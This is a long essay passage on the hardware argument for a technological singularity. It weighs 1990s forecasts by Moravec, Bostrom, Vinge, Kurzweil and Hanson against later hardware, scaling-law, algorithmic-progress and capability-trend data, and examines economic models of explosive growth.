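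Nine per cent is about 0.6 of the threshold. When outside inputs grow steadily, a loop of strength x multiplies the growth they produce by 1/(1 − x) in the long run. At x = 0.6, progress eventually becomes 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop. A small error in the estimate of x matters a lot because the multiplier is 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9, and at 1 growth no longer settles at a steady rate.

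The errors are probably not small. In a research note on the paper, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft (METR, 2026). They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also want companies to publish more data. For instance, the paper found no figures on how much of the companies' research spending goes on running AI models as researchers.

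The paper explains how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would look explosive while that half was shrinking, then stall until AI could help with the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some improvements also have low ceilings. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can at most double in speed.

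Successful AI brings in money, which pays for more chips and data. This economic loop adds to the software loop, so together they may pass the threshold even if neither would alone. The economic loop is slower, though, and is limited by electricity and capital. An acceleration could also stay narrow if AI keeps getting better at making AI training efficient but doesn't get much better at other work in the economy.

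Anthropic applies a simpler test to its models by asking whether AI has produced a sustained twofold acceleration, or about two years of progress in each year. By early October 2026 the company had not announced one. Such an acceleration would be easier to recognise than a self-sustaining loop, but it could occur without one. If the strength of the loop rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the long-run rate of progress would double from two and a half to five times what outside inputs produce alone. The loop would still not sustain itself, and progress would settle at the faster rate for as long as the supply of people, chips and money kept growing.

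## Testing whether more computing power produces machine intelligence

These loops matter to the singularity hypothesis only if the extra computing power makes machines more intelligent, which is premise 3 of the hardware argument. In the 1990s, no machine was close enough to human ability to test this directly, so forecasters estimated how much computing a human brain does and calculated when hardware would catch up. Hardware has since passed most of those estimates, so we can now compare the forecasts with what happened.

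### Estimating the computing power of the brain

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programmers had already written software for much the same job. He assumed the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. He judged the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 operations per second.

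The method has the advantage of not depending on how neurons work. In the commentary by Hanson and others, a reader, Paul Hughes, objected that structures inside each neuron might do much extra computing. Moravec replied that the retina's performance already includes whatever those structures contribute. That is a good answer for the retina, but it covers the rest of the brain only if the rest is similar. Sandberg doubted that it is, since the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network.

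Sandberg also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small by one or two powers of ten. But a smaller ratio would make the estimate too large, since scaling by neuron count gives only 10^12 to 10^13. Moravec preferred to scale by volume because evolution could as easily use two small neurons as one big one.

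Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, which a general-purpose computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match. This is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. No independent evidence supports that fraction. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the undisputed world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a personal computer that examined about 8 million positions a second. The same method applied to that match would give an estimate of the brain's power 25 times lower, so chess is not a reliable measure of it.

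Bostrom got a higher figure by counting connections. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17. He regarded this as close to an upper bound, because many neurons fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise, and a program could replace a group of a thousand neurons with something simpler.

Later estimates cover a wider range. Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks. Kurzweil used 10^16. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain by copying its workings at various levels of detail. Grace calculated what most of these amounts of computing power would have cost in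 2015. The table below applies her price to the other two as well.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost per hour in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | $3 |
| Open Philanthropy | 10^15 | $100 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 |
| Bostrom, from synapses | 10^17 | $10,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simplified neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | $1 billion |
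| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 10^25 | $1 trillion |

Computing at Moravec's figure costs less than the pattern suggests because Grace converts his instructions into a smaller number of arithmetic operations. The last three rows are less relevant to premise 3 than the others because they concern copying a brain, and a machine could be just as intelligent without reproducing the chemistry of neurons.

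Even a correct figure would not be a strict threshold for intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) mentions that a human-equivalent mind might run on weaker hardware and think slowly. A mind that needs 10^17 operations per second to think at human speed could run on a machine that does 10^14, but a day's thinking would take almost three years. Vinge considered this far-fetched because he expected programmers to need many attempts, which would take too long at that speed.

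### The dated forecasts and how they stand

Bostrom's dates follow from simple arithmetic. The fastest computer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching 10^14 takes about six doublings, and reaching 10^17 takes about 16. If speed doubles every 12 or 18 months, computers reach the lower figure in 6 or 9 years and the higher one in 16 or 24. Bostrom gives 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024, a year or two later than this calculation gives.

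These dates were for the world's best supercomputer. He allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get machines as powerful. For the software, he made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is lower, but his date is later because he assumed the hardware would have to fall to about 1,000 dollars. He thought nobody would use a 20-million-dollar machine to do what any person can do. Grace disagreed with the 1,000-dollar threshold. She calculated that a computer that lasts three years and replaces someone earning 50 dollars an hour should be worth about a million dollars, and hardware reaches that price about a decade before it reaches 1,000 dollars.

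| Forecast | What was to happen | Record by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2004–2008 | 10^14 operations per second in a supercomputer | Happened by 2005 |
| Bostrom, 2015–2024 | 10^17 operations per second in a supercomputer | Happened between 2016 and 2018 |
| Moravec, 2020s | 10^14 operations per second in a cheap machine | Roughly true from 2022, on graphics processors |
| Kurzweil, 2020 | 10^16 operations per second for $1,000 | Missed by a factor of about 100 |
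| Vinge, 2005–2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2029 | Human-level AI | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2045 | Singularity | Open |

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate overall. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in 2022 for 1,599 dollars, or less than 900 in 1997 dollars. It does about 8 × 10^13 operations per second. The match with Moravec's forecast is only approximate, since the card reaches that speed only on work that it can split into many parallel calculations.

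Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware. Computerwoche lists among his milestones a 1,000-dollar computer capable of 10^16 calculations per second in 2020. At the 2020 price of an RTX 3080 graphics card, 1,000 dollars bought about 4 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or perhaps four times as many on the shorter numbers used in AI. He also expected computers to simulate an entire human brain by 2025, but nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain.

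In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) kept his dates of 2005 to 2030 and observed that hardware still seemed to be on Moravec's track. The forecast period runs to the end of 2030, but hardware progress at the predicted rate shows only that one of the forecast's requirements is on schedule.

Kurzweil has kept his dates too. TIME reports that his 2024 book still puts the singularity around 2045, and Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* adds that he kept 2029 for human-level AI. In a Science Friday interview about the book, he said he had based most of his predictions on his chart of computing power for a fixed sum of money, which he described as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". In 2001 he had said the points curved upward. If the line is straight, he no longer seems to need premise 1 for his dates.

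*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of a bet on the 2029 date between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who believes that no computer will pass the test by then. Each of three judges will interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, a far harder test than a few minutes of chat. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether a computer will win Kurzweil the bet. In a copy of the page from October 2025, forecasters gave this an 85 per cent chance. A win would confirm a forecast about human-level conversation but would not test the forecast about 2045.

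According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expects a singularity in 2045, when the computing capacity produced each year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. At 10^16 operations per second for each of about 10^10 people, a billion times human capacity is 10^35 operations per second. The AI chips produced in 2025 had a combined capacity of roughly 10^22. Closing that gap by 2045 would require the capacity produced each year to grow about 4.5-fold annually for twenty years. At 3.3-fold, the recent growth rate of the stock of AI chips, it would take 25 years. At the recent rate of hardware progress for AI machines, with no growth in spending, it would take more than a century. Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient", since people also have to understand the software of intelligence.

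Premise 3 also claims that machines will go beyond the human level. Bostrom's simplest argument for this relies only on hardware. If an AI is as capable as a person and processors double in speed 18 months later, the AI can think twice as fast. He called a mind with roughly human abilities but much greater speed a weak superintelligence. Vinge made the same distinction between faster and better minds in 1993, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. It probably would not. Faster hardware can therefore speed up a mind directly, but improving the quality of its thinking also requires a change in design.

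### Moravec's claim and his critics

Moravec argued that AI improves at about the same pace as the computers available to its researchers, a stronger claim than that hardware would one day be sufficient. His evidence came mostly from robot vision. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 10 it could follow complicated grey patches, at 100 it could follow a road, and at 1,000 it could form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. Programs for reading text went through similar stages. In the late 1980s, at about 10 MIPS, they relied on features that programmers had defined by hand. At 100 MIPS, they began to learn new typefaces from examples.

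This also explained why AI had disappointed people during the three decades when its programs were limited to about 1 MIPS, which he considered barely the brainpower of an insect. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and he wrote that work long dismissed as fruitless was suddenly producing results, such as robots that drove across the country.

Hanson thought that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech, handwriting and chess because processor speed seemed to limit progress in those areas. They worked instead on problems where progress seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and they blamed the slow progress on how much knowledge people would have to encode. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect performance on those problems to follow processor speed.

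Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only conscious thought. He said that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the acquisition of that knowledge. Moravec never fully answered, though he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers an enormous amount of computing power.

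Hanson raised another objection, which tests how seriously to take the claim. If progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, a funding body should fire most of the researchers and buy bigger machines for the rest. Moravec responded with a model. In it, a researcher and a workstation each cost 100,000 dollars a year, and the workstation starts at 100 MIPS. Human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year.

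| Researchers kept | Computing power for each, compared with a standard workstation | Year in which the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Moravec slightly understated the gain. He seems to have left the fired researchers' salaries out of the computer budget. With that money, the last ten researchers would have almost 200 times the original computing power and reach the goal a year earlier. But he did not believe the plan would work, because he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time. Many contributions depend on luck, he argued, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

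This reply is much weaker than the original claim. Firing 99 per cent of the researchers brings the hardware forward by only six or seven years, and the model doesn't estimate how long the discoveries would take. Hanson asked for the missing equation relating successful trials to both computing power and the number of researchers. He added that if extra researchers never got less productive as their numbers grew, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

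Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, was surprised that Moravec emphasised speed so much. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences its computers would make per second, but the project achieved little. Duch listed problems that speed alone would not solve, including how to represent complicated knowledge and how to give a machine common sense. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most AI researchers thought. He pointed out that a human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's, whereas computers had fallen short of the human brain's computing power by a factor of a hundred million.

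Some biological evidence also suggested that scale matters. Moravec noted that the human genome, at a few billion bits, is too small to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so the brain must acquire most of its structure by learning. Bostrom described how the part of the brain that normally handles hearing became sensitive to visual features in newborn ferrets after researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to it. If the cortex is a general-purpose learner with a few simple rules, the necessary software may be fairly simple and hardware may be the main obstacle. Whales and dolphins complicate this view because some have larger cortices than humans but show no comparable abstract thought. Bostrom suggested that a small difference in what their brains are disposed to learn might explain this.

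### Murphy's Counterpoint

In his 1998 reply to Max More, Vinge considered how premise 3 might fail even if hardware kept improving. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why human-level AI had obviously never been possible. The analyst cites "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which a software system's maximum effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Vinge did not claim this was true.

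If each doubling of computing power added the same fixed amount to what software can do, exponential growth in hardware would bring only linear improvement in software. In Vinge's story, engineers keep trying to build larger systems and keep failing, because bugs and coordination problems offset the gains.

Vinge admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness" numerically, and the principle can be true on one scale and false on another. In chess, by Moravec's account, the best programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, when one beat the world champion, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. If speed accounted for all of the improvement, each doubling of speed added about 80 points, which is the logarithmic pattern the principle describes. But 80 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.6, so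 the improvement was exponential when measured in odds.

A machine whose performance grows logarithmically with computing power can still pass the human level if hardware keeps doubling for long enough, but the result depends heavily on how many doublings are left.

Vinge also suggested judging the likelihood of a singularity by how programming developed. If it remained careful, deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If people began to get the performance they wanted from very powerful hardware by unpredictable methods that resembled biology, he thought the singularity was likely. He thought that ten or fifteen years later the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms.

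### The hardware arrives

By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. Bostrom recorded this in a postscript to his paper and added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. So premise 3 is false if it means that human-level intelligence appears as soon as a sufficiently powerful computer exists somewhere.

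Neither Moravec nor Bostrom had claimed that Blue Gene/L would produce machine intelligence. It belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, and they expected AI researchers to have to wait for affordable machines. A fairer test came in about 2016, within the decade Bostrom had allowed, when Nvidia began selling the DGX-1 for AI research. It cost $129,000 and could do 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Many laboratories could now afford the computing power Moravec had estimated was needed, but nobody had human-level AI.

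Grace explained in 2015 that if hardware passes the computing power of the human brain and machine intelligence does not follow, hardware cannot be overwhelmingly important, and forecasts of machine intelligence should move later. But estimates of the brain's computing power varied so widely that nobody could be sure hardware had passed it.

Progress in those years supports Moravec more than the absence of human-level AI suggests. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual contest for recognising objects in photographs. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. Theirs had an error rate of 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. They trained it by backpropagation, a method from the 1980s that works out how much each connection contributed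 to an error. The main new ingredients were more than a million labelled photographs and two graphics cards made for video games.

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. He expected progress to come from discovering which learning rules the brain uses. Backpropagation worked for larger networks once people had enough data and computing power, and the neuroscience turned out to be unnecessary. This success came 14 years after Vinge proposed his sign. Nobody writes by hand the rules that such a network follows, and researchers study trained networks partly by experiment, much as they would study an animal.

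Estimates of the brain's computing power measure how fast a mind runs and leave out the computation needed for learning, yet training is the computationally demanding part of modern AI. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by the age of thirty a brain does about 10^23 operations at Moravec's rate, or about 10^26 at Bostrom's higher rate. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, a language model it described in 2020, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs passed 10^26 in 2025. General-purpose AI therefore became useful at about the time when training runs matched the computation a brain does in thirty years. The agreement may be partly luck, since a language model learns from far more text than anyone could read and starts without whatever evolution built into the brain.

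Moravec had anticipated this division of labour. He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning, and each robot to receive a finished copy. But he underestimated what people would pay. In the 1998 commentary, David Villa asked why nobody would spend 20 million dollars on a supercomputer that came close to human intelligence. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions and that too few people thought it would pay off. He was content to wait for hardware to become cheap, and expected AI around 2020. AI companies instead spent billions of dollars on single machines.

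### Scaling laws

Moravec had only a handful of examples to connect performance with computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured the connection across many language models of different sizes in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. They found that with a sensible choice of model size, loss falls with the computing power used for training, C, approximately as

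loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

A tenfold increase in C therefore reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a millionfold increase. The relation held over a very wide range of C, so developers could train small models and predict how well a much larger one would do at its training task. That gave them a reason to spend money on larger models before they had any results from them.

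The exponent is so small that, over a few powers of ten, the curve is hard to distinguish from a logarithmic one. Murphy's Counterpoint is therefore nearly right if progress is measured by loss. But the choice of scale matters, as it does in chess. With a small reduction in average loss, a model can go from usually getting a calculation wrong to usually getting it right, and no general formula converts loss into usefulness.

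Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the relation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their equation separates the size of the model from the amount of text it learns from:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, or adjustable connections, in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so developers must divide their computing power between a larger model and more text.

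DeepMind trained its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. To test their equation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla took about the same amount of computing to train and did better on nearly every test.

The equation also shows that a lack of knowledge can still limit modern AI, as Hanson argued. With the amount of text Gopher was trained on, the last term is about 0.25, however large N becomes. Even an infinitely large model would therefore have a loss of about 1.94, roughly what the equation gives for Chinchilla. Past a certain point, more computing power is of little use without more text to learn from. But Hanson was describing researchers who expected to enter the knowledge by hand, and with enough computing power a model can extract a great deal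 of it from text that people have already written. That also answers much of Duch's objection about common sense, at least for what people put into words.

Scaling laws describe one general kind of model, and only within the measured range. They don't imply that loss will reach a level corresponding to human intelligence, or that such a level exists. Still, they support a moderate form of premise 3, that more computing power has reliably improved AI systems when combined with suitable methods and enough data.

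### Hardware, spending and algorithms

Premise 3 has to connect with premises 1 and 2, which concern hardware progress, so the source of the computing power matters. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Computing power per dollar in leading AI machines grew by only about 32 per cent a year. Most of the rest came from larger budgets and longer training runs.

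Better algorithms add to this by achieving the same result with less computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly this happens. They found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and other colleagues used a different method, placing models and tests on a common scale to compare models that had never been given the same tests. Their estimate of algorithmic progress was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

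Combining these rates gives the growth in "effective" computing, the amount of computing the old algorithms would have needed to get the same result. The table uses 4.5-fold growth in training computation and the eight-month halving time. Its shares are percentages of the total number of doublings.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power per dollar | 1.32-fold | 11% |
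| Larger budgets and longer training runs | 3.4-fold | 48% |
| Better algorithms | 2.8-fold | 41% |
| All together | about 12.7-fold | 100% |

If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the highest current estimate, the share of recent growth due to hardware progress would fall to about 7 per cent. The calculation is rough, but no reasonable change to the inputs makes hardware progress the main source.

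The three sources are not independent, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the estimated gains from algorithms. In small experiments, the main inventions since 2012 explained less than a tenfold improvement out of an estimated total of 22,000-fold. Much of the remainder came from the transformer, the network design that replaced older ones after 2017. Its advantage grows with the amount of computing, from moderate at small scale to enormous at large scale. Some of the gains that the table credits to algorithms would therefore not have appeared without bigger machines. Researchers also use computing power to run experiments in their search for better algorithms.

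Over a longer period, hardware progress was indispensable. At the price of computing on the best machine in Moravec's table for 1997, training GPT-3 would have required about $84 billion worth of computers running for a year. No company would have paid that, but by 2020 the cost had fallen enough for one company to pay it as an experiment. Moravec was right that expensive computing had held AI back, but once enough computing became affordable, budgets grew and algorithms improved faster than hardware did.

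### The acceleration since 2024

AI capability itself seems to have accelerated recently. The most commonly cited measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to AI models and estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs.

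In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025). The horizon doubled about every 196 days across all models since 2019, and every 89 days for models since 2024. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by several groups put the recent doubling time at about four months, which is still much faster than before.

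The trend has become difficult to follow because METR's tasks are no longer hard enough for the newest models. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A longer horizon may also overstate how much more useful a model has become at a job. A model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks can't replace someone who has to succeed nearly always. Unlike much real work, METR's tasks also have clear goals that a computer can usually score.

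Epoch AI's Capabilities Index draws on a wider range of tests than METR's tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year. The rate seems to have jumped once, in 2024, and stayed fairly constant since.

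The index has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether going from 150 to 160 is as large a step in intelligence as going from 130 to 140. A steady rise on the index could correspond to accelerating or slowing progress on another scale. The index's makers also have to keep adding tests as models master the old ones, and the result depends partly on which tests they choose. But METR's measure, which uses a different method, shows a change of pace at about the same time as the index, so the acceleration is probably real.

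Hardware progress is a poor explanation for the near doubling in the rate of AI progress in 2024, because growth in computing power per dollar did not speed up enough that year to cause it. A change in how companies trained and used their models is a better candidate. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used "reasoning" model. OpenAI had trained it by trial and error to work through problems at length before answering, and it got better results when it used more computing power on each answer. Other companies soon did the same, and they were also spending much more on chips.

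The table above suggests roughly how little hardware progress would have done by itself. Suppose that METR's horizon doubles every four months and that a doubling of effective computing has the same effect whatever its source. If chips had kept improving while budgets and algorithms stayed constant, the horizon would have doubled about every three years. If chips had instead doubled in computing power per dollar every 12 months, the pace Moravec thought he saw in the late 1990s, and budgets and algorithms had grown as they actually did, the horizon would have doubled about every three and a half months instead of every four.

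## Testing whether machine intelligence would make growth explosive

Premise 4 of the hardware argument is that intelligent machines will make technological progress explosive. This is a much broader claim than that an AI system can finish longer software tasks, though such a system may be very useful. Vinge's reason was that minds make progress by trying out ideas, and machines would try them much faster than brains can.

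### The exchange between Hanson and Finney

In *Singularity*, a message to the Extropians list, Hanson (1998) argued that the controversial part of Vinge's prediction was its timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that another billion years of progress could produce superhuman machines and a barely imaginable world. Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the transformed world a few years later. Hanson saw little reason in economic history to expect such speed, since growth had risen for millennia without faster brains and had then hardly responded to faster processors.

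Finney replied the same day, in a post collected by Finney and colleagues, that many things affect the rate of progress, so the early growth does not rule out an effect from computers. Rough figures also support his suggestion that computers were still too weak to matter. In 1998 a few hundred million personal computers, at around 100 MIPS each, did well under a millionth as many operations as six billion brains do on Moravec's estimate. The AI chips made in 2025 do about 1 per cent as many operations as the world's brains on Moravec's estimate, and about a thousandth of 1 per cent on Bostrom's higher one. If the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will overtake the brains in about four years on Moravec's estimate and about ten on Bostrom's. Slow growth so far is therefore weak evidence against Finney's view.

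Hanson thought an economy dominated by computers could double every two years, which means growth of 41 per cent a year. That is perhaps too slow for Vinge's scenario, but economists who study the question now usually call growth above 30 per cent explosive. Hanson therefore considered explosive growth possible by today's definition, but doubted there would be a transformation within months.

Finney also thought that economic growth might be the wrong measure, because laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could take them up, with some people pushing ahead and others hanging back, a strain he called "social shear". Hanson answered that people have always had more ideas than they could carry out, and that how fast they can absorb changes has long limited growth.

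### More's two assumptions

Max More identified two assumptions in Vinge's scenario, and Vinge quoted them in his reply. The first is that superintelligence will follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically. The second is that once superintelligence exists, everything will change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More objected to the first by pointing out that people already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone much smarter. A machine might think faster than a person, but a community of researchers can also solve a problem faster by dividing it up. He thought speed would not make a major difference without better ideas about intelligence, and that large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries. This doubt is reasonable for a single machine but weaker for millions of copies, which could divide up the work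 as well as think faster. He considered that case too, and expected impressively swift improvements but no sudden break.

His objection to the second assumption was about dependence on slower people and organisations, and he supported it with an example from business computing. Companies had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

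Vinge said little about either objection. In his experience, most people found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step beyond them, so he spent most of his reply imagining how AI might never reach human level. He referred to his earlier argument about simulation to address the speed of the transition. He still expected it to be extremely fast, though he wrote that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He left More's second objection unanswered because he did not explain how a fast thinker would get around slow experiments and slow organisations.

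### What explosive growth requires

Hanson had already tried to work out what would have to happen for an economy to grow explosively. In *Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?*, the June 1998 paper for the *Journal of Transhumanism*, Hanson starts from people's willingness to invest. People prefer consumption now to consumption later, by about 3 per cent a year on his estimate. If they also expect to be richer later, they need a further reward for waiting. With typical attitudes to risk, he gets

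return on investment = 3% + growth in consumption per person

With growth of 2 per cent a year, investors need a return of 5 per cent. If consumption per person doubled every two years, they would need about 38 per cent, even on the least profitable project that anyone funds. One very profitable technology is not enough, because competitors start exploiting it earlier and spend more on it until the expected profit is no better than elsewhere. A technology can therefore make the whole economy grow explosively only if it raises the returns on almost every kind of investment.

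Bottlenecks make explosive growth difficult. Hanson observed that even free electricity generation would have only a minor effect in the short term, since most of what consumers pay for is transport. Similarly, computers had become much cheaper, but training people to understand both computers and a particular business had not.

Hanson did not rule out explosive growth. In his model, growth becomes unlimited as the fraction of capital that people devote to making more capital approaches the fraction of the returns that investors keep. By his estimates, the first fraction was 13 per cent of the second in 1750, 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. If the trend continued, the ratio would reach 100 per cent in about 2150. But four data points are a poor basis for a forecast 150 years ahead, and Hanson warned that his growth figure for 1750 was very crude.

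### Growth when machines replace workers

On 30 September 1998, about three weeks after his answer to Finney, Hanson announced a model of an economy in which machines could do people's jobs, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* explains why computers could have a modest effect for decades and then a dramatic one.

At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs they are best at. Each job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that keeps a company's accounts makes its sales staff more productive, and wages rise with the economy. Once computers become cheaper than people at most jobs, employers can buy a computer instead of hiring another worker. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, unless customers pay extra for human service. People can still become richer if they own a share of the computers.

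Hanson assumed that labour contributes 25 per cent of output and ordinary computers 2 per cent, and that computer prices halve every two years. The economy in his model grows by 4.3 per cent a year without machine intelligence, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 per cent a year with it, doubling every 18 months. Growth is faster because the labour force can grow as fast as factories can make computers, and each new worker costs less than the last. If people keep a fifth of labour's original contribution, the economy doubles every 27 months.

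Faster hardware progress would speed up economic growth considerably. Putting other rates into Hanson's formula, with machines doing all the work, shows the economy doubling in about 10 months if computing power per dollar doubles every year. If computing power per dollar doubles every 30 months, as estimated for recent AI machines, the economy doubles in about 23 months. Growth is explosive by the 30 per cent standard in both cases, even though hardware improves at a steady rate, so this premise doesn't need hardware progress to accelerate.

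The doubling times are probably too short, because Hanson let new machines appear instantly and never wear out. But he called his estimates conservative because he had left out learning from experience. In a version that includes it, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months once machines take over about 4 per cent of labour's contribution. If they take over a little more, steady growth is impossible and the growth rate keeps rising. A result this sensitive to one number is hard to trust, and Hanson did not use it for his main estimates.

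### World history as a sequence of growth modes

Hanson thought history made an economy that doubles every 18 months less absurd than it sounds. A farmer in 1700 would have found modern growth equally hard to believe. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The table gives his preferred fit from the May 2000 revision.

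| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Growth is exponential within each mode, and each mode is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. A curve combining these modes typically differs from the data by 1.7 per cent, while a single diverging curve differs by 10 per cent and reaches infinity in 2004. *A note on historical economic growth* mentions both continuous acceleration and a few jumps to new modes as possible readings of history. If there were jumps, another one may be possible.

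Hanson estimated the size of the next jump in growth by assuming it would resemble an earlier one, which would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. But a second model, a simple sum of four exponentials, fitted the data almost as well and gave doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. The possible dates for the jump varied even more, with several already past and others ranging from 2032 to 2162.

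Hanson's other forecasts from 1998 were also inconsistent. His 5 June post, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), puts the arrival of a faster growth mode about 50 years away, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the machine intelligence paper, he cited a median projection of about 2025 for an economy that doubles every year or two. In 2026, the economy still takes decades to double. By the December revision of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), he described the evidence for a new mode as weak.

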